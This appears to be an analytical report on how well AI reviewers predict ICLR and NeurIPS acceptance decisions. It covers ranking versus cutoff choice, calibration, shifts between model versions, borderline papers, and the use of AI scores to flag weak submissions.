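ICLR 2027 will be a hard test of whether earlier results hold. Its reviewers rate papers from 1 to 4, and Arbuzov and colleagues counted about 3.1 reviews per paper on November 6, 2026, down from about four in recent years. Unless more reviews arrived later, decisions may depend more than before on which reviewers a paper gets.

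## Why can a system rank papers well and still decide badly?

To predict decisions, a system has to give better papers higher scores and then choose a cutoff score above which it accepts them. AUC measures only how well the scores order the papers. Accuracy, recall and F1 also depend on the cutoff, so a system that orders every paper correctly can still do no better than a coin toss with a bad cutoff.

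Suppose a conference accepted three of six papers. An AI reviewer gave the accepted papers 9, 8 and 8, and the rejected ones 7, 7 and 6. Every accepted paper scored higher than every rejected one, so AUC is 1. The verdicts depend on the cutoff:

| Accept papers scoring at least | Accept recall | Reject recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 | 100% | 33% | 67% |
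| 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 9 | 33% | 100% | 67% |

This reviewer's scores are two points too high, so a cutoff of 6 gives some wrong verdicts, even though a 6 on ICLR's scale means marginally above the acceptance threshold. Subtracting two from each score would make every verdict right without changing the order of the papers.

### Good rankings with bad cutoffs

Konan and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 in three setups on ICLR papers, half of them accepted.

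| GPT-5.5 setup | AUC | Papers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent (Codex) | 0.667 | 10% | 55.3% |
| Text, no agent | 0.681 | 50% | 64.4% |
| Page images, no agent | 0.692 | 74% | 63.4% |

The three setups rank papers about equally well. To see how much accuracy the agent loses through its cutoff, suppose the scores of accepted and rejected papers follow bell curves of equal width. The best accuracy that any cutoff can reach on a balanced set is then

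best accuracy = Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUC) / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an AUC of 0.667 this gives 62%, almost seven points more than the agent achieved. For PaperScorer's AUC of 0.736 it gives 67%, close to the 68.3% that Konan and colleagues measured.

A cutoff can still be wrong after it is adjusted. By default, GPT-5.5 rejected far too many papers. After tuning, it accepted too many when it read images of the pages. A rating from 1 to 10 allows only a few possible cutoffs, and moving the cutoff by one step can change the verdict on many papers.

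Wen came close to testing the second step alone by giving general models only the human ratings of each ICLR 2025 paper. GPT-5 predicted 86% of decisions correctly, Gemini 2.5 Pro 84%, Claude Haiku 4.5 81% and Qwen-turbo 76%. Wen's simple cutoff on the average rating did better, at about 91%. The models had enough information to rank the papers, but they didn't know how high the ratings had to be for ICLR to accept a paper.

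Models also differ in the average score they give. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong et al., 2026) compared 12 models with human reviewers on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. On ICLR 2025 papers, Llama-3.3-70B's scores were on average 1.81 points higher than human reviewers' scores and GPT-5.4's were 0.54 points lower, so a cutoff of 6 is much harder to reach with GPT-5.4 than with Llama-3.3-70B.

Even half a point matters because so many papers are close to the acceptance cutoff. *Learning What Evaluators Value* modeled ICLR 2026 and found that 38% of submissions could cross the cutoff if one reviewer changed a rating by one level. With four reviewers, that change moves the average by half a point.

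### How bunched ratings hide a ranking

Ratings can also be too coarse to show how a model ranks papers. Guo asked 20 models to review 24 ICLR 2027 submissions on the conference's four-point scale, where 1 and 2 mean reject and 3 and 4 mean accept. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, while human reviewers did so in 60 of 72. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each gave 23 of the 24 papers a 2.

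On 40 decided ICLR 2026 papers, excluding any that a model recognized, the models' percentile estimates were much more informative than their ratings.

| Model | AUC of ratings | AUC of percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.49 | 0.66 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.84 | 0.92 |

The two GPT models' ratings did no better than chance. The 95% intervals for their gains from using percentiles are wide (0.05 to 0.30 for Sol and 0.09 to 0.32 for Astra), but both exclude zero. The AUCs themselves are weak evidence of how well the models would do on ordinary ICLR papers, because a fifth of the set were orals and another fifth were rejected papers with very low ratings.

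Ties explain the difference. When a model uses only two ratings, most pairs of an accepted and a rejected paper get the same one, and each tie counts as half in the AUC. In that case

AUC = ½ + ½ × (share of accepted papers rated higher − share of rejected papers rated higher)

which is the same as balanced accuracy. Codex accepted 15% of the accepted papers and 5% of the rejected ones. Judged by these verdicts alone, about 82% of pairs are ties and the AUC is 0.55. Its ratings from 1 to 10 break many of those ties and raise the AUC to 0.667.

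Finer scores help only if the model can tell the papers apart. Guo also tested 24 papers that had won awards at major conferences. GPT-6.1 Sol placed the typical award paper at percentile 56.5, the same as the typical ICLR 2027 submission, and GPT-6 Astra placed them at 59 and 58. Gemini 4 Argon separated the groups, placing the typical award paper at 77 and the typical submission at 58.

Older models rated papers too high and within too narrow a range. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, GPT-4o-mini rated the abstracts of 232 ICLR 2025 papers from 1 to 10, and 97% of its ratings were between 6 and 8. Its AUC was 0.682, but with the study's cutoff of 6 it correctly identified only 4.3% of the rejected papers. Its accuracy was 42.2%, compared with 60.3% for rejecting every paper.

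Asking a language model for harsher reviews may lower its scores but leave them clustered. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) reports that a language model's ratings would have led to the acceptance of 95.8% of the papers that conferences had rejected. Most ICLR papers received an 8. When the prompt told the model to be a tough evaluator, about 73% received a 6, which is still on the accept side of ICLR's scale.

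Another approach is to have the model compare papers in pairs and build a ranking from the results. Zhang et al. (2025), in *From Replication to Redesign*, found that this identified high-impact papers better than ratings did, though it selected papers on less novel topics and favored some institutions more. For predicting human scores, *Comparative Evaluation* suggests keeping ratings and adjusting the cutoff instead. It compared ratings with an Elo system, which updates each paper's score after every comparison, as in chess. On 11,513 papers, Elo looked better at a fixed cutoff of 6 because it spread scores more evenly around that cutoff. But when each method's cutoff was set to reject the correct share of papers, ratings did better, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.112 compared with 0.079 for Elo. Ratings also took about a quarter as many calls to the model.

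### What the training mix does

A trained model learns where to draw the line partly from the share of accepted papers in its training data. The odds it gives a paper combine that share with the evidence in the paper:

odds of acceptance = (accepted / rejected in training) × strength of the evidence

In a collection where ICLR accepted 31% of papers, the first factor is 31/69. The model predicts acceptance only when its odds exceed even, so the evidence has to favor acceptance by more than 2.2 to 1. With equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, any evidence in favor is enough.

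Konan and colleagues trained models both ways and tested them on balanced sets. The table shows accept recall minus reject recall, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean a model leans toward rejection.

| Training and cutoff | ICLR, images | ICLR, text | arXiv, images | arXiv, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real acceptance rate | −9.2 | −34.5 | −43.0 | −49.8 |
| Real acceptance rate, tuned cutoff | −6.0 | +27.9 | −10.8 | +8.7 |
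| Equal numbers | +1.8 | −6.6 | −3.2 | −1.6 |

Tuning the cutoff on separate papers helped three of the models, but it pushed the ICLR text model almost as far in the other direction. That can happen when many papers have nearly the same score, because a small move in the cutoff then changes many verdicts. Konan and colleagues chose balanced training for PaperScorer, which needed no tuning.

Prompts can shift the line just as far as training can. Konan and colleagues tried many prompts on Qwen2.5-7B before training it:

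| Prompt | Accept recall | Reject recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request for a verdict | 99.4% | 0.9% | 50.2% |
| Same, with an instruction to be critical | 97.9% | 4.3% | 51.2% |
| Full review form, instruction to be critical | 67.3% | 31.8% | 49.5% |
| One accepted and one rejected example | 37.5% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| Two rejected examples | 2.8% | 97.9% | 50.3% |

The model went from accepting nearly all papers to rejecting nearly all of them, but its accuracy stayed at chance. Its AUC was 0.496, which means it ranked papers no better than at random, so a better cutoff would not have helped.

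### Calibration by temperature scaling

Some systems rank papers well and put the line in the right place but are too confident. Temperature scaling corrects this with a single number. It starts from the log-odds that the model gives to acceptance:

ℓ = ln P(Accept) − ln P(Reject)

The calibrated probability of acceptance is then

*p* = σ(ℓ / τ + ln(π / (1 − π)))

where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)) turns log-odds back into a probability, τ is the temperature and π is the acceptance rate. A temperature above 1 pulls probabilities toward the acceptance rate, and one below 1 pushes them away from it. The second term is the adjustment for the real acceptance rate, and it is zero on a balanced set.

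Konan and colleagues chose the τ that gave the highest probability to the real decisions on a separate set of papers, a criterion that heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The resulting τ was 1.25 for the version of PaperScorer that reads ICLR page images and 1.50 for the arXiv version. Both values are above 1, so both versions had been overconfident.

Suppose the ICLR version gives "Accept" a probability of 90%, or log-odds of 2.20. Dividing by 1.25 gives log-odds of 1.76, a probability of 85%. If the conference accepts 31% of papers, the second term subtracts 0.80, and the final probability is 72%.

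On balanced tests, temperature scaling reduced the expected calibration error from 0.049 to 0.031 for ICLR page images and from 0.069 to 0.024 for arXiv page images. It didn't change any verdicts or the papers' ranking. PaperScorer accepts a paper when ℓ is above zero, meaning its calibrated probability is above π, the conference's acceptance rate. At a conference that accepts 31% of papers, it therefore accepts a paper with a 40% chance of acceptance. This is why fewer than half of its accept verdicts were right at ICLR's real acceptance rate. A user who wants most accept verdicts to be right needs a cutoff of 50%, which will produce fewer accept verdicts.

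Good calibration doesn't imply a useful ranking. A program that gave every paper a 31% chance at this conference would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't rank them. Konan and colleagues also tested Jev, a cheaper commercial model that returns an acceptance probability. After calibration, its probabilities were roughly accurate, but they never exceeded about 60%, so it couldn't single out likely acceptances.

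### New model versions move the line

A cutoff that works for one model may not work for its successor. The twenty models in Guo's study, released between February and November 2026, all reviewed the same 24 papers with the same prompt. Human reviewers gave these papers a 3 or 4 in 31% of reviews.

| Model | Release (2026) | Papers accepted | Median percentile | Rank correlation with human ratings |
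|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | 82% | 55 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | 46% | 55 | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 54% | 62 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 17% | 51 | 0.52 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September | 12% | 45 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 79% | 75 | 0.41 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | September | 33% | 58 | 0.31 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October | 8% | 58 | 0.43 |
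| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | November | 8% | 56.5 | 0.49 |

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 matched the human ranking about equally well, but Opus 4.6 accepted nearly seven times as many papers. OpenAI's models were strict in every generation, accepting between 0% and 29% of papers.

Guo then repeated the comparison on randomly drawn submissions, in a test registered in advance. On 183 papers, the share accepted fell from 62% with Opus 4.6 to 10% with Opus 5.5. Verdicts on 95 papers changed from accept to reject, and none changed the other way. On 60 papers, the share fell from 68% with Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% with Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Chance variation between runs can't explain these drops, because rerunning the same version on the 24 papers changed only one to five verdicts.

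The Opus and Gemini models became stricter in different ways. Opus 4.6 gave a 3 to papers it placed above about the 42nd percentile, while later Opus versions required the 52nd to 58th. Opus 5.5 also placed papers at lower percentiles. The two Gemini models had similar cutoffs, at about the 60th and 62nd percentiles, but Hydrogen placed the papers much lower than the other model did.

Newer models are sometimes more lenient. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had pairs of open models score research proposals derived from machine-learning papers. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by a third of a standard deviation. Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score, although it wrote a different assessment of each one. The number of defects it listed separated good proposals from flawed ones better than its predecessor's had, so the failure was in converting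 the assessments into scores.

### Why stating the acceptance rate didn't help

One possible remedy is to tell the model the conference's acceptance rate. Guo's standard prompt said only that most submissions are not accepted and that the model should neither inflate nor deflate its scores. Guo tried replacing that sentence with a 30% acceptance rate and an instruction to give a 3 or 4 to roughly the top 30% of papers.

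| Prompt | Opus 4.6 accepts | Opus 5.5 accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82% | 12% |
| Standard sentence removed | 95% | 21% |
| 30% acceptance rate instead | 92% | 12% |
| Standard, with a one-line system prompt | 57% | 12% |

Giving the 30% figure made both versions slightly stricter than giving no guidance, but they stayed 79 points apart on the papers both reviewed, and neither came close to 30%.

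One likely reason is that a model reads one paper at a time, so it can't count how many it has accepted and has to guess where the top 30% begins. Under the standard prompt, Opus 4.6 set its cutoff at the 42nd percentile, far below the 70th, where the top 30% actually begins. The Qwen models in PaperScorer's tests also accepted nearly every paper when the prompt gave the 30% figure.

Another reason is that the versions differ in more than the final verdict. To show this, Guo took the reviews of 79 papers by Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 and removed all scores and recommendations. Each version then rated both critiques of each paper in a new session, without seeing the paper. The table gives the share of critiques rated 3 or 4, with Guo's two batches of papers combined.

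| | Rated by Opus 4.6 | Rated by Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Critique by Opus 4.6 | 28% | 49% |
| Critique by Opus 5.5 | 0% | 7% |

In their original reviews, Opus 4.6 had accepted 65% of these papers and Opus 5.5 had accepted 14%, a drop of 51 points. Guo divides the drop into three parts:

- The critiques account for −35 points. Switching from the older critique to the newer one lowers the accept share by 28 points when Opus 4.6 rates them and 42 when Opus 5.5 does, and the average is 35.
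- The rater accounts for +14 points, because Opus 5.5 was more generous than Opus 4.6 toward the same critique.
- The verdict accounts for −30 points. Opus 4.6 accepted far more papers in its own reviews (65%) than its critiques alone seemed to justify (28%). For Opus 5.5, that difference was only 7 points.

The critiques accounted for −51 of −71 points for the Gemini pair, but only −4 of −25 for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol. However, both GPT versions rejected nearly all the critiques, which left little room for a difference between them.

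The Opus critiques caused the same 35-point drop when GPT-6.1 Sol was the rater, so the effect did not depend on a model rating its own writing. Tone explains part of the drop, which shrank to 24 points after GPT-6 Astra rewrote every critique in neutral language. The rewritten Opus 5.5 critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses against 30 of the papers and found support for 83% of those from Opus 5.5 and 87% of those from Opus 4.6. If that check is reliable, Opus 5.5 mostly found more real problems, and a longer list led to a lower rating.

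The effect of the rater is less stable. In a test on 22 papers where the raters could also see the paper, Opus 5.5 became the stricter rater, by 14 points. The critiques still accounted for −36 points.

### Rankings survive better than verdicts

Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 differed by 44 points in the share of 57 papers they accepted, yet the percentiles they gave those papers correlated at 0.73. Some of the difference in ranking was real and not just variation between runs, because two runs of the same version correlated more closely, at 0.94 for Opus 4.6 and 0.87 for Opus 5.5. Correlations between models varied more in other model families. The two Gemini models correlated at 0.44 on 24 papers and 0.77 on 60, and two versions of OpenAI's smaller Luna model correlated at 0.10.

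If rankings stay mostly the same across versions, accepting a fixed share of papers should give more consistent decisions than using a fixed rating cutoff. Guo tested this by accepting the 30% of papers that each version ranked highest.

| | Same verdict, by rating | Same verdict, top 30% | Expected by chance, top 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 5.5, 56 papers | 32 | 46.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash and 4 Hydrogen, 60 papers | 27 | 50.0 | 34.8 |

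The half paper comes from averaging over random ways to break ties. Agreement rose from 57% to 83% for Opus and from 45% to 83% for Gemini. Still, more than a quarter of the papers that one version selected were not selected by the other. The verdicts did not become more accurate. Balanced accuracy against the human ratings changed by between −0.07 and +0.03, and all the intervals included zero.

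Zhang and Yang found more reordering in their open models, where 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were different after a version change. Some of that was random variation between runs, but the new version added 12 to 35 percentage points.

Zhang and Yang propose testing each new model version on items of known quality before using it, which takes about 200 calls. If more than half the scores fall on one value, or good and flawed items score almost the same, users should not deploy the new version. If the ranking has changed more than it does between runs of the same version, they should rescore everything or keep the old model. If scores have only risen or fallen overall, a new cutoff is enough. Zhang and Yang chose the limits for these rules after seeing some of their data, then applied them unchanged to the switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The test indicated that recalibration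 was needed, and recalibrating reduced pass/fail disagreements on proposals from 33% to 19%.

### Does a cutoff from one year work in another?

There is little direct evidence on whether a cutoff fitted to one year's papers works for another year's. Guo cites a study of ICLR reviews by Yang and colleagues, published in the journal *Publications* in 2026, which fitted a separate cutoff for each model on ICLR 2025 papers and found that the cutoffs also worked on ICLR 2024. But ICLR used the same rating scale and accepted similar shares of papers in both years, and the study tested the cutoffs on an earlier year rather than a later one. A change of rating scale can also make a cutoff fail, as happened to Wen's in 2026.

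Guo's data suggest that cutoffs for AI ratings can shift even with the same model. Opus 4.6 accepted 82% of the 24 ICLR 2027 submissions but only 28% of the ICLR 2026 papers it didn't claim to recognize. Guo selected the two sets differently, so the gap isn't a clean measure of change between years. But all five models that reviewed both sets placed the 2027 papers 9 to 20 percentiles higher, and because Opus 4.6 had a low cutoff, it accepted many more of them.

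A conference can't fit a score cutoff to this year's decisions before it has made them. It can instead accept a fixed share of submissions from the top of the ranking, which requires only an estimate of the acceptance rate. That works with thousands of submissions, but an author checking a single draft has nothing to rank it against.

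## Which papers can be predicted?

A system that is 68% accurate overall can be more accurate on some papers than on others. Konan and colleagues ranked their ICLR test papers by average reviewer rating, as a percentile within each year, and measured accuracy at each level. All the models were most accurate on the lowest-rated papers. They were close to chance on papers in the middle, with the lowest accuracy between the 40th and 50th percentiles. Among the top-rated papers, the version of PaperScorer that reads page images was accurate again, while the GPT and Gemini models wrongly rejected many.

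### The two ends of the scale

ICLR rejects nearly all of its lowest-rated papers and accepts nearly all of its highest-rated ones, so a model's accuracy on each group depends heavily on how often it predicts acceptance. A program that rejects 80% of papers at random would be correct on roughly 80% of the lowest-rated papers and 20% of the highest-rated ones.

The GPT and Gemini models' trouble with the top-rated papers may therefore come largely from their cutoffs. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted only 34% of papers when it read page images, and GPT-5.5 rejected too many by default. After Konan and colleagues tuned its cutoff, GPT-5.5 with page images recognized 87% of accepted papers, so it can't have missed many of the best-rated ones. The breakdown by rating probably uses untuned verdicts, and it doesn't show that these models are unable to recognize excellent papers. PaperScorer's result is more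 informative because it accepts about half of the papers, so a preference for one verdict can't explain its accuracy on both the best- and worst-rated papers.

Nobody knows a paper's rating before reviewers have read it, but PaperScorer's confidence can partly substitute for it. On the balanced ICLR test, PaperScorer was at least 70% confident in its predictions for a third of the papers, and nearly 80% of those predictions were right. This implies an accuracy of about 63% on the other two thirds.

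### Why the middle is hard

Human decisions are also least stable in the middle, because committees disagree most often about papers with an even chance of acceptance.

At NeurIPS 2021, area chairs noted whether they were sure of a decision or whether the paper could move up or down. Beygelzimer and colleagues recalculated the disagreement rate between the two committees, counting their decisions as consistent if one committee had marked its own as movable toward the other's. The rate fell from 23.0% to 16.0%, so about 62 of the 203 disputed papers were borderline in this sense.

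Jung and colleagues counted 9,549 ICLR papers with an average rating between 5 and 6, about a third of their collection. In this group, reviewers' stated confidence was almost the same for accepted and rejected papers, but the speed and length of authors' replies were linked to acceptance. A program that reads only the paper can't take those replies into account. The replies were not linked to acceptance among high-rated papers, 93% of which were accepted.

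Even Wen's models, which predicted decisions from the ratings, were also right only about half the time on borderline papers with conflicting scores. A program that could work out every paper's average rating from its text would therefore still predict decisions on these papers poorly.

Wen then looked at rejected papers that models given the reviews had predicted ICLR would accept. Their average rating was 5.63, compared with 4.41 for easily predicted rejections and 6.77 for easily predicted acceptances. Their ratings were lopsided, with mostly favorable scores and a few very low ones, though they were no more spread out than those of the easily predicted rejections. Wen concludes that one strong objection can be enough to get a paper rejected.

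The evidence for a veto is weak, because Wen doesn't compare these papers with accepted papers with the same average rating. Huang's rule for predicting ICLR decisions from ratings, fitted to 28,476 papers, suggests that disagreement among reviewers matters little once the average is known. An extra point of standard deviation in a paper's ratings lowers its chances about as much as a drop of 0.04 in the average. But the rule measures spread in general and might miss the effect of a single very low score.

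### A registered test of flagging weak papers

If predictions are most reliable for the weakest papers, a system might be useful for flagging them even if it can't predict most decisions. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (Georgantas, 2026) tested this use on 300 ICLR 2026 papers with AIPR, a commercial product that Georgantas founded and runs. To limit the influence of that interest, Georgantas published the hypotheses, main metrics and exclusion rules before comparing any score with a decision. Georgantas later released the scores and analysis code but kept the grading prompts secret. Georgantas calculated two kinds of confidence interval differently than planned, but did not change the thresholds for success.

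AIPR reads a paper's PDF and scores its novelty, rigor, applicability, clarity and citations from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average in which novelty and applicability count most. A second pass checks the comments against the paper and searches for missing citations. That search failed during the study, so every paper got a perfect citation score, but leaving that score out barely changes the results.

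The sample had 150 rejected papers, 100 posters and 50 orals. AIPR graded all 300 with GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 100 of them again with the full GPT-5.4. The table divides the 300 papers into rough fifths by score, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

| AIPR score | Rejected | Posters | Orals | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44–63 | 53 | 4 | 2 | 90% |
| 64–66 | 40 | 10 | 2 | 77% |
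| 67–69 | 25 | 22 | 9 | 45% |
| 70–71 | 17 | 23 | 9 | 35% |
| 72–81 | 15 | 41 | 28 | 18% |

The AUC was 0.82, with a 95% interval of 0.78 to 0.87. With GPT-5.4 it was 0.87 (0.79 to 0.93), and ICLR had rejected all 15 papers in the lowest group. The middle group in the table has nearly equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, much as in PaperScorer's results.

Georgantas also gave GPT-5.4 the same 100 papers and, in a one-paragraph prompt, asked for a score from 0 to 100 and a brief reason. The scores had an AUC of 0.80. The full system's AUC was 0.07 higher, but the difference could be due to chance (95% interval −0.01 to 0.16, *p* = 0.09), and with 100 papers the test could reliably detect only a difference of 0.10 or more. The full system used about 288,000 tokens per paper, compared with 37,000 for the short prompt.

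AIPR's scores varied less than the short prompt's when each method scored ten papers again, with a typical standard deviation of 0.7 points against 2.8. This consistency doesn't show that AIPR can distinguish between papers, since a program that gave every paper the same score would not vary at all. AIPR's scores are also close together, so a change of a few tenths of a point can still move a paper past many others.

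### What extra orals do to the AUC

Orals made up a third of the accepted papers in this sample, but only about 4% of those at ICLR 2026. If orals are easier to tell from rejected papers than posters are, including more of them raises the AUC, which is a weighted average over the two groups:

AUC = share of orals × AUC for orals + share of posters × AUC for posters

Suppose a program scores an oral above a rejected paper 95% of the time and a poster above a rejected paper 70% of the time. If orals make up 4% of accepted papers, which is their real share, the program's AUC is 0.04 × 0.95 + 0.96 × 0.70 = 0.71. If they make up a third, its AUC is 0.78.

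Adjusting the sample to the conference's acceptance rate doesn't correct this. Georgantas adjusted to a rate of 27.4%, which counts the 150 accepted papers as about 57. Those 57 are made up of 38 posters and 19 orals, so a third are still orals, when the real mix would be about 54 posters and 2 orals. The AUC doesn't change, because it doesn't depend on the acceptance rate. Correcting the mix requires weighting posters and orals separately.

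Correcting the share of orals to its real value lowers AIPR's overall AUC by only about 0.01, because the counts in the table give an AUC of about 0.79 for posters and 0.84 for orals.

The extra orals therefore can't explain why AIPR did so much better than a similar model in another study. Konan and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini on ICLR papers, and its AUC was at most 0.65, compared with AIPR's 0.82. AIPR used a finer scale, a longer prompt and the whole PDF, including material after the references that Konan and colleagues cut. The files of accepted and rejected papers might also differ in ways that reveal the decision. Georgantas writes that AIPR graded the submitted PDFs and never camera-ready versions, but doesn't report how often names or similar marks appear in each group. Konan and colleagues list the original 2026 submissions as not public, so the graded files may at least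 include changes from the rebuttal.

### Posters, orals and award papers

Separating accepted from rejected papers is easier than picking out the best accepted ones. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions matched by topic: 100 accepted as orals, 100 accepted as posters and 100 rejected. All three models rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones, but none rated orals significantly higher than posters. GPT-5.4 and Claude each gave both groups a median rating of 6, and Gemini gave both a median of 8. The human reviewers' average ratings did differ, with medians of 5.33 for posters and 6.5 for orals.

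Human ratings had an advantage here, because the people who chose the orals could see them. Averages of several ratings also separate papers more finely than one rating on a six-level scale. The sample may be smaller than described, because the published statistics for accepted and rejected papers fit 100 and 50 papers, not 200 and 100. With those smaller numbers, the AUC was 0.79 for GPT-5.4, 0.75 for Claude, 0.69 for Gemini and 0.92 for the human averages. If the comparison of orals with posters used only 50 of each, it would probably have missed a modest difference, such as orals scoring higher in 60% of pairs.

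AIPR's scores show a similar pattern. Based on the counts in the table, a randomly chosen oral scored higher than a randomly chosen poster about 58% of the time, a difference from 50% that could be due to chance. Among posters alone, the scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with the human ratings.

Human committees don't reproduce these choices well either. At NeurIPS 2021, the two committees made a total of 54 selections for talks or spotlights. In 26 of those cases (48%), the other committee rejected the paper, according to counts published by Beygelzimer and colleagues. For posters, the share was 51%. The other committee accepted all six papers chosen for full talks, but only as posters. A model that can't tell which papers were chosen for full talks and which for posters may therefore be missing a distinction that another committee wouldn't have made.

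Guo's award-winning papers are a harder test. The table excludes papers that a model recognized and shows how many of the rest received a 1 or 2, which mean reject on ICLR's four-point scale.

| Model | Award papers rated 1 or 2 |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 18 of 20 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 of 20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 of 12 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5 of 10 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 6 of 16 |

Four of these models (all but Fable) had 12 papers in common, and all four gave 6 of them a 1 or 2. For the two GPT models, this mostly reflects the bunching of ratings again, but their percentiles didn't distinguish the award papers either. Claude Opus 5.5 placed the typical award paper at percentile 51, only slightly above the typical submission at 45.

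Excluding recognized papers may have removed the most famous winners, and award committees can be as inconsistent as other committees. But models also differ in how much weight they give the same fault. All four models found the same mismatch between the abstract and a later section of one ICML 2026 award paper, and they rated the paper 4, 4, 3 and 2.

### Other choices that change the score

Dropping borderline papers from a test makes any system look more accurate. Suppose a third of all papers are borderline, and a system is right about 50% of those and 77% of the rest. Its accuracy is 68% on all the papers, but it would be 77% without the borderline ones.

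A test set can unintentionally leave out papers with middling ratings. Guo's set of 40 decided ICLR 2026 papers includes rejected papers with average ratings of 5 or more and of 3 or less, but none in between. The average rejected paper that year had a rating of 3.96, so the typical rejection is missing. Some of the papers are easier to predict than usual and others are harder, so it is hard to tell whether Gemini 4 Argon's AUC of 0.92 on this set is too high or too low.

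Withdrawn papers are mostly weak, so leaving them out usually makes a test harder. Suppose a program correctly labels 67% of rejected papers and would label 85% of withdrawn papers as rejects. Counting withdrawals as rejections would raise its reject recall to 74%, given the numbers of rejected and withdrawn papers at ICLR 2026. Georgantas excluded 5,188 withdrawn papers and describes them as withdrawn before review, but almost all withdrawals at ICLR 2025 came after the reviews. AIPR's sample therefore has unusually strong accepted papers and lacks many of the weakest submissions.

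Guo used only papers posted on arXiv, which also removes weak ones. In a random search of ICLR 2027 submissions, the arXiv papers had an average first-round rating of 2.19, compared with 2.01 for the others, and came from a somewhat different mix of research areas. Guo reweighted the comparison with human reviewers to correct for the difference in ratings, but not for the difference in areas.

### What a flag is worth

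The evidence is strongest for using an AI reviewer to flag weak papers for human attention. AIPR's lowest group contained 35% of the rejected papers and 4% of the accepted ones. Georgantas estimates that about 96% of flagged papers would be rejects at ICLR's acceptance rate of 27.4%, but that rate counts withdrawn papers, which the sample excludes. At the 39% acceptance rate among decided papers, 93% of flagged papers would be rejects, compared with 61% of papers picked at random.

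ICLR 2026 decided on 13,763 papers. If AIPR performed as well on all of them as it did on the sample, it would flag about 3,000 rejected papers and 200 accepted ones. Only six accepted papers in the sample scored low enough to be flagged, so the 200 could be from about 100 to 450.

The effect of a false flag depends on how the conference uses the flags. Georgantas recommends only that a person take another look. If that meant one extra review per flagged paper, ICLR would need about 3,200 more reviews, an increase of 4%. If the conference gave flagged papers fewer reviews or none, around 200 papers that it would have accepted could be rejected. Reviewers who see the flag might also judge the paper more harshly, which the study didn't test.

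An AI system can make a sound criticism of a paper and still predict the wrong decision. AIPR gave relatively low scores to two papers accepted for oral presentation because their theoretical claims went too far. Human reviewers had raised similar concerns, but one of those reviewers still rated one of the papers 10 out of 10.

Another review of a clearly weak paper will also rarely change the outcome. *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) argues that conferences should use AI rankings to find borderline papers and send the extra reviews there, since those decisions are the most likely to change. A system can recognize that a paper is borderline without predicting whether it will be accepted. The proposal would also assign some of the extra reviews at random, so that people can't infer from a fourth review that a paper is borderline.

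A paper without a flag may still be unsound. ICLR had rejected 15 of the 84 papers in AIPR's top group. AIPR, using GPT-5.4, scored one well-written paper 77 even though its reviewers considered it a trivial combination of existing methods. AIPR also can't rerun experiments, so it may miss faults that only show up when someone tries to reproduce the results.

Which papers get flagged also depends on the model. Only 59% of the papers in GPT-5.4-mini's lowest fifth were also in GPT-5.4's lowest fifth, even though both ran the same AIPR prompts. A fixed rating cutoff makes the problem worse, because one version can give far lower ratings than another. Flagging a fixed share of papers from the bottom of the ranking would keep the number of flags steady, but a conference would still have to check how many good papers each new model flags.

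## Does agreement with past decisions make an automated reviewer trustworthy?

Developers usually cite an AI reviewer's agreement with past decisions as evidence that it judges research well. That conclusion follows only if committees accept better papers than they reject, the system matches their decisions by judging the research, and the agreement continues once authors know that a program will read their papers.

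Two systems that predict decisions equally well can differ widely in how well they judge quality, depending on why their verdicts match the decisions. For a rough calculation, suppose both score 68% on a balanced test, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.36 between verdicts and decisions. Suppose also that decisions correlate at 0.6 with the true quality of the papers, a figure nobody can measure. If one system's verdicts match the decisions only because both depend on quality, its verdicts correlate with quality at 0.36 / 0.6, or 0.6. If the other's verdicts match only because it picks up on things that committees reward but that are unrelated to quality, its correlation with quality is zero.

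### The case for trusting a match

Conference decisions are made independently of the AI reviewer being tested. Its developer can choose papers that make it look good, but can't change what the committee decided. Other ways of grading AI reviewers lack this advantage. Comparing the wording of AI and human reviews rewards imitation, and asking another language model to grade the AI reviews adds a second system that nobody has checked.

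Human committees are also inconsistent. One NeurIPS committee's decisions predict another's with a balanced accuracy of about 66%, and the best programs do about as well on ICLR papers. If this much disagreement is a reason to reject AI reviewers, it is also a reason to reject human committees.

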